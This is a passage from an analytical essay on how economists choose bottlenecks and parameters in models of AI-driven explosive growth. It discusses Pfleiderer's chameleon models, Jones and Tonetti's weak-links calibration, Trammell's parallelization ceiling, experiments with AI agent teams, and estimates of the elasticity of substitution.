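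The sceptics' own starting point, steady growth, also depends on tuning. Davidson found that models of steady growth usually need a parameter to have one exact value, and that the slightest change sends growth towards infinity or down to zero. The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes the same criticism of the simplest explosive models, in which diminishing returns come back if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. Both criticisms are fair, but the second is weaker when machines also do the research, because Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for the exponent is then only 0.68. If a modeller has set a parameter to the one value that keeps growth at 2%, the model is not evidence that growth will stay there.

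### Chameleon models

Even when there is no failed prediction to explain away, an economist can start from a result, ask which assumptions would produce it, and build a model from them. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, calls this theoretical cherry-picking in *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020; earlier version in Spanish, *Camaleones*, 2014) and notes that people may do it without realising.

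He sees nothing inherently wrong with working backwards. A theorem by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller gives the conditions under which a company's mix of debt and shareholders' money doesn't matter, which helps show why it might matter in practice. A growth economist could likewise work out how low a cap on automation would have to be to keep growth below 30%. That would be useful as long as the economist presented it as the answer to that question and not as a forecast.

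Such a model causes trouble when people use it as a chameleon. They present its conclusion as a fact about the world, often as policy advice, but when someone questions the assumptions, they say that it is only a model and that all models simplify. In the passage Foss (2014) quotes in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, Pfleiderer describes how the conclusion comes to be treated as "innocent until proven guilty".

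Pfleiderer's main example is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, which concludes that banks should rely heavily on borrowed money. Their model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and managers' bad incentives. He compares it to an imaginary paper that recommends drinking alcohol during all waking hours, using a model that leaves out liver disease and drunk driving. *The Economist* nevertheless cited the banking result in an article questioning whether banks should have to hold more capital.

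Pfleiderer proposes filtering models before applying them, by asking whether their critical assumptions fit what we already know. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object that economists should test doubtful models against data instead of rejecting them in advance. They have a point where data exist. But nobody has data on a fully automated economy, so we have to rely heavily on checking assumptions when we judge models of explosive growth.

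A sceptic's model could also be a chameleon, a model that people use to guide policy but call illustrative when its assumptions are questioned. For example, a modeller could make the bottlenecks strong enough to give 4% growth, and a finance ministry could cite the result as a reason not to plan for anything faster. If asked how they chose the strength of the bottlenecks, the modeller could then say that the numbers were never meant to be realistic.

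The Foundation for American Innovation essay accuses believers of something similar, an "assume a can-opener" argument. In the joke, a shipwrecked economist with only tins of soup proposes to assume a can-opener. The believers assume AI that can do every job. Their result is respectable as a claim about what would happen if such AI existed, but it becomes a chameleon when someone quotes the growth rate without that condition.

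Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI say GATE is for qualitative insight, not precise predictions, yet they use its $25 trillion investment figure as a reason to think current investment is too low. This is somewhat inconsistent, but they openly report the mismatch with actual investment and say the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

### A model without frictions is not neutral

Adding nothing to a model doesn't avoid these problems, because omissions shape its results too, as GATE's missing land term showed and as Pfleiderer points out for models in general. If GATE's builders had released it with all the frictions switched on and a button to remove them, the mathematics would be the same, but critics might now be asking whether anyone who pressed the button was forcing the model to explode. The burden of proof shouldn't depend on which version is the default. Adding a friction and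 leaving one out both need a reason, so sceptics can't add whatever they like.

### Signs that the conclusion came first

Since people can select assumptions without noticing, asking modellers about their motives won't settle much. It is more useful to look at how they worked. Several things should make a reader suspicious of a sceptic or a believer:

- The modeller stopped making changes as soon as the answer looked reasonable.
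- Every change pushes growth in the same direction.
- The strength of a bottleneck or feedback loop has no source, or the modeller chose it after seeing the output.
- The paper reports no runs that gave an unwelcome answer.
- The modeller can't name an observation that would justify removing the addition.
- A surprising result set off a search for errors, but an expected one did not.

GATE's add-ons show some of these signs. All three slow growth as Epoch AI uses them, and its researchers might not have looked for missing accelerators if the model had forecast 4% growth. But they didn't stop when the answer became comfortable. They published a combined run in which growth still exploded, which someone determined to get ordinary growth probably wouldn't have done. Potlogea and Ho also cite criticism from both directions as a reason to take GATE's results seriously. This defence is weaker,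 because a forecast of 23% can have critics on both sides and still be far too high.

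## Finding independent evidence for a bottleneck

A bottleneck can be real even if the modeller only looked for it because a forecast seemed absurd. Astronomers found Neptune in a similar way, after Uranus's orbit didn't match their predictions. But the modeller needs a reason to include the bottleneck that would also persuade someone who had never seen the forecast.

The claim that a shortage of electrical transformers will hold back AI describes a mechanism, because a data centre needs a grid connection and a grid connection needs transformers. Manufacturers' delivery times would provide evidence from outside the growth model. The claim also implies that transformer prices should rise as construction speeds up, which could turn out to be false. By contrast, the claim that "frictions will take ten percentage points off growth" has no mechanism, no outside evidence and no consequence that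 anyone could check separately.

### The acceleration that never came

Around 1990, economists built models in which the growth rate of technology depends on the amount of research:

g = λ × X^σ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, X is research effort, λ is a constant, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much extra research helps. If σ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate.

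*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) reports that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States grew more than fivefold after the early 1950s. With σ = 1, that should have raised growth from 2% a year to 10%, and even with σ = 0.5 to about 4.5%. But *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that income per person grew by 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by only 1.74% a year after 1970.

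Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept the idea that research drives growth but made ideas harder to find as technology advances. In Ha and Howitt's notation, he added a term in A, the level of technology:

g = λ × X^σ × A^(φ−1), with φ below 1

The exponent on A is negative, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth steady, research effort must grow (1 − φ)/σ times as fast as technology. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort rises eightfold each time technology doubles, which implies a ratio of about 3. Research effort would then have to grow by 6% a year to keep technology growing at 2%.

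Jones built his equation to fit flat growth, but it also has consequences he did not design it to produce. Population limits the number of human researchers in the long run, so long-run growth depends on population growth. Research subsidies can't raise long-run growth permanently. If research effort starts to grow more slowly, productivity growth should eventually fall too.

### A rival explanation with a different future

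Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998) explains the same facts differently. A larger economy supports more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own research. Young's example is contraceptives. People benefit from having more types to choose from, but if every type needs its own researchers, a larger research workforce may not improve any of them faster. In the equation, research effort per product replaces total research effort:

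g = λ × (X/Q)^σ

If research effort and the number of products, Q, both grow fivefold, growth stays the same, even though ideas have not become harder to find.

The two explanations agree about why growth stayed flat but can disagree about AI. Suppose technology grows at 2% a year, AI then raises research effort eightfold and keeps it there, and the human population doesn't change. With σ = 1 and Bloom's figure for Jones's equation, technology would grow as follows:

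| Explanation | Growth at first | Growth once technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | 16% | 2% |
| More products, in line with population | 16% | 16% |
| More products, in line with research effort | 2% | 2% |

A modeller who chooses one of these because it fits the twentieth century is also choosing a forecast, and twentieth-century data provide little evidence about which forecast is right.

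Ha and Howitt looked for data that would distinguish between the explanations. After 1953, the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds. With the values used in the table, Jones's equation implies that a sudden fall of this size would have lowered growth from 2% to about 1.3% within fifteen years. US productivity growth did not fall dramatically. Young's explanation requires only that a country keep spending a steady share of its output on research, and the US share stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% every year from 1957 to 2000. Jones's equation also produced worse forecasts of productivity outside the sample, because it kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen.

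These results count against Jones but aren't conclusive. Peter Howitt helped develop the rival theory, and he and Ha concede that it doesn't fit the path of productivity much better. Temporary forces may also have delayed the slowdown. In one of Jones's later models, about 80% of US growth in the second half of the century came from forces that can't continue forever, such as rising education and a growing share of people in research.

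Bloom and colleagues provided a better test by studying individual industries. If researchers are merely working on more products, research on any one product should be as productive as before. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which applies Jones's equation to AI, notes that steady progress required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

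This evidence could easily have supported Young instead, and collecting it didn't require a growth forecast. It makes diminishing returns within a field one of the best-supported bottlenecks in growth theory. The strength of diminishing returns across a whole economy is less certain, because researchers can move to new fields where ideas are still easy to find.

### Ten minutes in a robot factory

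Jones's equation lets technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers. Suppose a hundred engineers would double a factory's productivity in five years. With σ = 1, about 26 million engineers would do it in ten minutes. With a smaller σ, it would take more engineers, but they could still do it in ten minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. In his example of a factory that makes robots, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and some steps can't start until others finish. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would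 have to build it first.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, including Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents. At any moment, this technology sets a limit beyond which more research effort adds nothing.

AI research could reach the ceiling for two reasons. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten each run. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code. The ceiling might therefore jump when AI takes over research, but it would still exist.

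Economists began studying parallel research long before the debate over AI forecasts, and for unrelated reasons. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled how many competing projects the US Air Force should run at once.

The effect on growth depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose AI does all AI research, and each doubling in the quality of its algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes 50% more useful research than the last. The first doubling takes a year.

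- **The ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers.** The usual result survives. Each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, and the equations give a singularity after four years.
- **The ceiling rises more slowly than the number of researchers, but fast enough for progress to accelerate.** If it rises by 75% with each doubling, each doubling takes about 14% less time than the one before, and the singularity comes after seven years.
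- **The ceiling rises just fast enough to keep growth steady.** With a rise of 50%, every doubling takes a year. Automation may have made growth faster than it was, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion, but he objects to the usual evidence for one, that algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them. That evidence is not enough if useful research can grow more slowly than the number of researchers. He also believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the ceiling has. If so, we can learn little from past data about how fast the ceiling rises.

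### What experiments with AI teams have measured

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Keeping the problem and the period fixed would help separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of research.

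He wrote in July 2026 that the parameter "has barely been studied". Since then, several groups have published relevant results. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc from scratch. One agent's program passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that.

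Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that a team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried large teams. But reorganising the same 100 agents into ten separate teams and keeping the best team's result gave scores 8% to 30% higher than using one large team.

The result closest to Trammell's proposal is less encouraging for those who expect fast research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth task, automated research on nanochat, a small language model.

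Large groups of agents can work on one problem. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Human researchers helped coordinate the work by moving agents between problems and passing on insights. Nobody tried a single agent, so we can't tell how much the additional agents contributed.

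Better coordination also seems to help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote code for AI chips that took 2% to 28% less time to run than code from agents working independently. Coordination needn't use much computing power either. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinating agent accounted for about half a percent or less of the text the system processed, compared with 8% to 11% in a rival design.

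These experiments give a rough idea of where the ceiling is for tasks that last hours or days. None of them measures how fast the ceiling rises as technology improves, which determines which of Trammell's three cases applies. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the same task with several generations of coordination tools while keeping the underlying AI model the same.

A modeller therefore has good reason to stop assuming that research can use unlimited effort at once, and to publish results for all three cases. The evidence doesn't yet justify presenting steady growth as the forecast. The ceiling also doesn't apply to ordinary production because, as Trammell points out, an economy that doubles all its inputs can at least do everything twice.

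### Two stories behind one shock

Central banks use models in which prices and wages adjust slowly and random shocks push the economy up or down. In *New Keynesian Models*, Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan (2008) objected to how economists had built these models. Modellers had added shocks and other features to fit the national data better, then estimated the new parameters from the same data. Under the critics' stricter rule, every new parameter needs new evidence about how individual people or firms behave.

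Chari and colleagues mainly criticized the wage-markup shock in Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's 2007 model, a version of which the European Central Bank used. The markup is the gap between workers' actual pay and the lowest pay they would accept. In the model, it changes because employers find it easier or harder to substitute one kind of worker for another. When Chari and colleagues estimated the shock as a change in how easily workers can be substituted, with an average markup of 50%, its standard deviation was more than 2,500%, which is too large to be plausible.

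The data fit at least two other explanations equally well. Unions might have gained bargaining power, in which case the fall in employment is wasteful and the central bank should try to offset it. Or people might have started to value their free time more, in which case the fall is efficient and the bank should accept it. Even if a model fits past data well, a central bank can't use it to decide what to do unless the model can distinguish these explanations.

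Chari and colleagues also criticised a feature that conflicts with independent evidence. Inflation tends to persist, but simple versions of these models couldn't reproduce this. Modellers therefore assumed that firms unable to choose a new price raise the old one automatically in line with recent inflation. This improved the fit to national data, but shop prices don't behave that way, as the critics show with the price of a package of toilet paper in a Chicago supermarket from 1991 to 1993. The choice matters a great deal because a sudden cut in inflation is very costly in a model with automatic price rises and costs almost nothing in one without them.

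The defenders replied in *Unemployment in an Estimated New Keynesian Model* (Galí, Smets and Wouters, 2011) by adding data on the unemployment rate, which can distinguish the two explanations of the wage-markup shock. Unemployment rises when unions push up wages, because more people want jobs than can find them, but falls when people want more free time, because some of them stop looking for work. Adding the unemployment rate reduced the share of the variation in output over ten years attributed to the wage-markup shock from 45% to 17%.

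This reply was constructive but did not fully meet the critics' standard, because unemployment is another national statistic rather than evidence about individual workers or firms. *Unemployment and Business Cycles* (2016) adds that the method relies on powerful unions throughout the labour market, a questionable assumption for the United States. Galí and colleagues accept that their account of wage-setting may look unrealistic if taken literally, but defend it as a simple modelling device.

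The fall from 45% to 17% suggests that the critics were right about the earlier version. A parameter estimated only by closing the gap between a model and the data will absorb the effects of whatever the model omits. A bottleneck in GATE would do the same if someone made it just strong enough to bring growth in 2027 down from 23% to 3%. Its estimated strength would include the effects of investors' caution, construction delays and every other omission, and the modeller would then carry all of them forward to 2050 as if they were one permanent barrier.

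### When realism makes a model worse

Adding a bottleneck to a model can make the model less accurate, even if the bottleneck certainly exists. Philosophers call restoring a model's missing details de-idealization. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that these details can rarely be restored one by one. Omitted factors depend on one another and on what is already in the model, so adding one can change what the other parts mean.

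Suppose historical data show that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 60% instead of 100%, because a fifth of their work duplicates someone else's. If a modeller uses the 60% and then adds a 20% penalty for duplication, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 28% in the model. The 20% is the right size for duplication, but adding it makes the model less accurate because the 60% already included it. Anyone who adds Trammell's ceiling to a model with returns estimated from past research risks the same kind of double-counting.

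Knuuttila and Morgan also warn that a more concrete model isn't necessarily more accurate. In the 1920s, the economist Frank Knight described an ideal "economic man" with perfect knowledge of the present and future. Making him realistic would take more than adding some uncertainty. Knight distinguished risk, which we can describe with probabilities, from true uncertainty, which we can't. He also came to think that a man who knows everything needs no intelligence and is no more than a slot machine. A realistic version would have to reason, which is far harder to model.

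GATE's uncertainty add-on raises the same difficulty. The planner knows every possible ceiling on automation and the odds of each, so it faces only what Knight called risk. Real investors don't know all the possibilities, and they may respond by waiting, copying one another or rushing in. The add-on makes the planner less perfect without necessarily making it behave more like real investors.

Modellers still have reason to add realistic features. *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling* describes three models of competition between firms, two of which can be seen as more realistic versions of the first, and concludes that pessimism about adding realism in this way is largely unfounded. Chua and Luo (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue from examples in physics that scientists can check a simplification without completely reversing it, for instance by comparing models or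 by measurement. A growth modeller can likewise test whether a missing bottleneck matters before building a full model of the economy around it.

### Questions to ask of a proposed bottleneck

The following questions apply to a sceptic's bottleneck, and most apply equally to a feedback loop proposed by someone who expects explosive growth.

- **What exactly runs short, and who has to wait for it?** "Research needs tests that take a week" is a mechanism. "Progress is always slower than people expect" is not.
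- **Would the evidence exist if nobody had made the forecast?** Counts of researchers and records of shop prices would. A strength chosen to give 3% growth would not.
- **Could another mechanism explain the same data?** If so, the modeller should run both and see whether they give the same long-run forecast.
- **Has the bottleneck ever been the main constraint?** If it hasn't, past growth can show that it was weak enough not to matter, but not how strong it will become.
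- **Does the evidence come from a similar setting?** Data on human research teams may not apply to AI agents, and six-hour software tasks may not resemble years of research.
- **Do the model's other parameters already include it?** If they do, the modeller has to re-estimate them when adding the bottleneck.
- **Which route to explosive growth does it slow?** A limit on research may leave automated production untouched.
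- **What would we see within a few years if the bottleneck weren't there?** The modeller should write down the answer before running the model.

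## Choosing how strong the bottleneck is

A modeller who has shown that a bottleneck exists still has to decide how strong to make it, and this second decision can matter more than the first. Few economists doubt that some tasks are hard to replace with others. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same advance in AI can raise output more than four times as much. (Here σ again means the elasticity of substitution, not the research exponent in Ha and Howitt's equation.)

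Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model is a good example, because they fitted it to US data going back to 1950 and published enough numbers for readers to vary σ.

### Fitting weak links to history

In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use machines for a task as soon as they are cheaper than people. But the tasks are weak links. The newest full version of the paper, from March 2026, sets σ at 0.3.

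Automating a task doesn't immediately raise productivity, because firms switch when machines and workers cost the same. The benefit comes later, as productivity at that task grows at the rate machines improve. To measure this benefit, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines took over in each decade. Official statistics don't record that, so they asked ChatGPT, after considering paying research assistants to read the history of every industry.

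Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. It first listed at least 100 tasks that an industry can't do without and that people could in principle do. Then it estimated how far machines had taken over each task in selected years. They took a simple average across tasks. For the private business sector, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

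In their January slides for *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call this their "one heroic measurement" and list Google's Gemini as a check on ChatGPT. The March paper gives no margin of error, though they plan to repeat the exercise many times to get one. The instructions to ChatGPT may also bias the result. In the example they print, for the car industry, ChatGPT had to leave out any task that didn't exist 75 years ago. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task. If people have instead moved into new tasks, such as repairing computers, the true automated share is below 81% and automation has been slower than 1.7% a year.

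The value of σ also changes how the model accounts for past growth. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year after 1950. Automation contributed by concentrating people on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect is 1.7% divided by (1 − σ), or 2.4% when σ is 0.3, which leaves −0.1% for everything else, including people getting better at their work. Nearly all of the growth in overall productivity must then have come from better machines, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

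With σ = 0.1, the same data imply a lead of only 2.2 points, and with σ = 0.5 a lead of 6.2. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lead falls to 0.1 points.

Raising σ therefore speeds up growth in two ways. Scarce tasks hold output back less, and fitting the past data requires a faster rate of machine improvement. A modeller who changes σ but keeps the other parameters fixed gets only the first effect.

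### Infinite productivity on a third of the economy

Jones and Tonetti also give a formula that isolates the first effect. Suppose a group of tasks earns a share s of all income, and machines suddenly become infinitely productive at them. Output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula follows from the CES function by the same steps as GATE's worked example, in which AI supplied unlimited labour on a third of tasks. But here, in a competitive market, the term that drops out can be measured by the group's share of income, which is easier to observe than its share of tasks.

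Workers earn about two thirds of US income. If half of that pays for cognitive work, s is 1/3. With σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work would raise output by about 19%. With σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with GATE's σ of roughly 0.61 it is 87%.

For software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, the gain is 2% if σ is 0.5 and 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Jones still used the 2% gain in a talk to Stanford alumni in May 2026, after the paper had changed σ to 0.3.

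The 19% gain also depends on the assumption that the half of the workforce that machines displace does nothing, because the formula holds work on the other tasks constant. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks, and the stock of machines used for those tasks stayed the same, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Labour mobility is an explicit setting in GATE, but here the assumption is easy to miss.

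GATE would give an even larger gain than 87%, because its only weak links are the tasks that workers do. Total labour and ordinary capital combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If digital workers took over half of all paid work at no cost and the displaced workers stayed idle, GATE's output would double. Both models have weak links, but the same event raises output by 19% in one and 100% in the other.

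### Two futures and a threshold

A one-time gain doesn't show whether growth explodes, so Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. They run this loop with two calibrations.

The first scenario continues past patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth.

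The second run lets all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The run starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual trend. It is therefore safer to read the result as an explosion within 40 years of a break from past trends than as a forecast for the 2050s.

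Whether growth can explode depends on a number called Φ, which measures increasing returns. When total output rises by 1%, the extra output pays for research and machines, and Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises as a result. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, because each round of this feedback loop is stronger than the last. If Φ is below 1, the rounds get weaker and growth settles at a steady rate.

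Φ is 0.95 when past patterns continue and 2.06 in the computer calibration. With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 0.95%/(1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. The economy takes centuries to get near that rate, which is why growth in 2075 looks ordinary. At a Φ of about 0.97, long-run growth of total output would exceed 30% a year.

Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for Φ. Add the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks (0.5%, a figure they chose "via introspection") to the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), then divide by the initial growth of total output, 3%. Keeping ChatGPT's automation rate of 1.7% and changing only σ gives:

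| σ | Gain if a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive | Approximate Φ if past patterns continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.30 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 87% | 1.61 |
| 0.7 | 158% | 2.06 |

The rule is rough, giving 0.98 where the full model gives 0.95, but it puts the threshold at a σ of about 0.32, barely above the value that Jones and Tonetti use. With σ = 0.7, just continuing past trends gives the same Φ as their computer scenario. ChatGPT's estimate matters as much. If the automation rate were half as high, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth a little over 1% a year, while a rate a fifth higher would raise Φ to about 1.14.

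A likely misprint shows how close the model is to the threshold for explosive growth. The March paper gives 3.46 for the parameter that determines capital's long-run share of income. That value implies a capital share of 41% and a Φ of about 1.14, which is above the threshold. The neighbouring figure in the row, 3.93, implies the capital share of 36% and Φ of 0.95 that the paper reports, so the two numbers were probably swapped. In the paper's data, the capital share in 2023 was 42%, higher than either value implies.

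Everything so far assumes that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also run a case in which 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year even with Φ at 2.06. In another case, which they label −3%, machines can do every task with room to spare, and growth explodes even with Φ at 0.95. They admit that they can't tell from historical data which case is right, and include them to illustrate the possibilities. The three paths look alike for decades, so the eventual outcome depends on an assumption about the last few tasks.

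### How σ fell from 0.5 to 0.3

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti published a version of the same paper with σ = 0.5. In that version, Φ was 1.40 and growth exploded if past patterns continued. Two months later, with σ = 0.3, growth no longer exploded under that condition.

They gave reasons for both values. In January they called 0.5 a common choice in research on tasks and cited a survey of published estimates, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), for a median of around 0.5. In March they cited the same survey for a mean of 0.3. The survey finds an average of about 0.9 in published studies, which falls to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and weak methods. Those corrections may well be right, but a reader who takes the raw average would conclude that weak links hardly matter.

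The change can't all be attributed to σ, because Jones and Tonetti also raised the initial growth rate from 1.4% to 2% and lowered the machines' lead from 5 points to 3.6. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less than Φ did. Projected income in 2060 was 19% above its old trend in the January version and 13% above it in the March version. Even with a Φ of 1.40, their rough formula puts infinite income 178 years away.

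Both versions are labelled preliminary, and the March version added the computer scenario, which makes growth much faster. Someone trying to remove explosive growth from the model's results would be unlikely to add that scenario.

The value of σ may have changed again. Bayesian Investor's July critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives σ as 0.2 and growth in 2040 as 13% in the fastest scenario. Jones's slides from May also show growth reaching 13% in that scenario, up from just under 10% in the March paper. A lower σ should slow growth, so if σ did fall to 0.2, another change to the model must have raised growth by more than the lower σ reduced it.

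### What the estimates measure

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how easily firms replace labour with capital, but σ in the models measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti explain why these differ. When wages rise, firms shift towards tasks that use less labour, and they also automate some tasks. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, but σ covers only the first, so the estimates are an upper limit on σ.

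This is a good argument for a low value, but not for 0.3 in particular, because if the upper limit is 0.3, σ could easily be 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also cite recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If those are upper limits, Jones and Tonetti's old value of 0.5 is still possible.

Their second piece of evidence comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We should expect such a fall if computing can't easily replace other inputs, so it supports a σ below 1, but it is much weaker evidence of how far below 1 σ is.

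Suppose computing power grew a hundredfold relative to output while computers kept doing the same tasks. With σ = 0.3, computers' share of income would have fallen by a factor of more than 40,000. A fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.93. Keeping σ at 0.3 requires assuming that computers took over many new tasks. That is plausible, but it makes the estimate of σ depend on the history of automation again.

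GATE's choice has the same problem. Epoch AI based its ρ of −0.65 on economy-wide estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87. That range matches the one in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a review of 77 studies that covers substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. If these figures are upper limits, GATE's σ of 0.61 is probably too high and its bottleneck too weak. GATE also sets the elasticity between total labour and ordinary capital at 1, although the review's estimates for that relationship are below 1.

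Even someone who accepts the range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ has to choose whether to average the endpoints in σ or in ρ. Averaging in σ gives 0.66, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.52. Averaging in ρ gives −0.69, which corresponds to a σ of 0.59. GATE's value lies between these, closer to the second. If a third of the economy is infinitely automated, the gain is 120% with the first method and 81% with the second.

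Averaging the results instead of the parameter makes a far bigger difference. Output rises 39% at σ = 0.45 and 15-fold at σ = 0.87. Someone who thinks these two values are equally likely should expect an average rise of about eightfold, far more than the rise at either midpoint. The formula is so steep near σ = 1 that even a small chance of easy substitution largely determines the average.

### The same records, two opposite answers

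Research has its own σ, which measures how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is above 1, millions of AI researchers could keep improving algorithms with the chips that already exist. If it is close to 0, progress requires more chips, however many researchers there are.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to pay. Their baseline estimate of σ is well above 1, which makes computing power and staff substitutes. A second estimate, which accounts for the growing size of the largest models, is close to 0, which makes them complements.

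An invented example shows how the same records can support both. Suppose computing becomes four times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 32 times as much of it per researcher. Use rose far more than the price fell, which implies a σ of 2.5.

Now suppose an experiment is informative only if it is about as large as the leading models, which have also grown 32-fold. Companies are then running the same number of useful experiments per researcher as before, even though each one costs eight times as much relative to pay. The price change has not affected this ratio, so σ is 0.

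The dispute is about whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. More accurate spending records wouldn't settle that, and four companies over a decade is a small sample. Until someone measures how well small experiments predict results at full scale, a modeller's choice between the two estimates will largely determine whether the model shows that software alone can cause an explosion.

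### Will parameters from the past survive AI?

Even a perfect measurement of σ might not hold in the future. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January version of the weak-links paper, Coey (2026) doubts that parameters fitted to past decades will stay the same as AI improves. Jones and Tonetti treat the difficulty of finding new ideas as fixed, but Coey suggests that AI could reduce it by making earlier work easier to find and combine, and by helping scientists choose which ideas to pursue.

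The change wouldn't have to be large. Jones and Tonetti rely on Bloom and colleagues' eightfold figure for how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI lowered that to sevenfold, Φ in their formula would rise from 0.95 to just over 1, and growth would no longer settle at a steady rate. Coey relies on anecdotes to claim that AI is having this effect, and says it is still early. But when such a small change matters in a model, historical evidence is not enough to rule out an explosion.

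Coey also points out that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, and has no separate stock of digital workers that can grow faster than the human workforce. He doesn't build an alternative, and concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than modelling them.

Bayesian Investor disputes the calibration on different grounds, expecting robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ hardly matters, because it describes how much human tasks hold back output, and growth will soon depend on few human tasks. This follows in the model, because full automation removes the bottleneck at any σ. But the argument then depends on the date for robots, which the critique supports mainly by extending trends in cognitive work to physical work. Bayesian Investor expects the model to give fast growth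 with these assumptions but doesn't report running it.

Jones and Tonetti have a reasonable case for starting from history. They describe earlier papers on AI and growth as showing what is theoretically possible, and want to replace freely chosen parameter values with measured ones. People also expected electricity and semiconductors to change everything, but US growth stayed near 2% a year. Jones adds the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 robot race. Anyone who expects the parameters to change this time should say which ones, by how much, and what evidence would show it.

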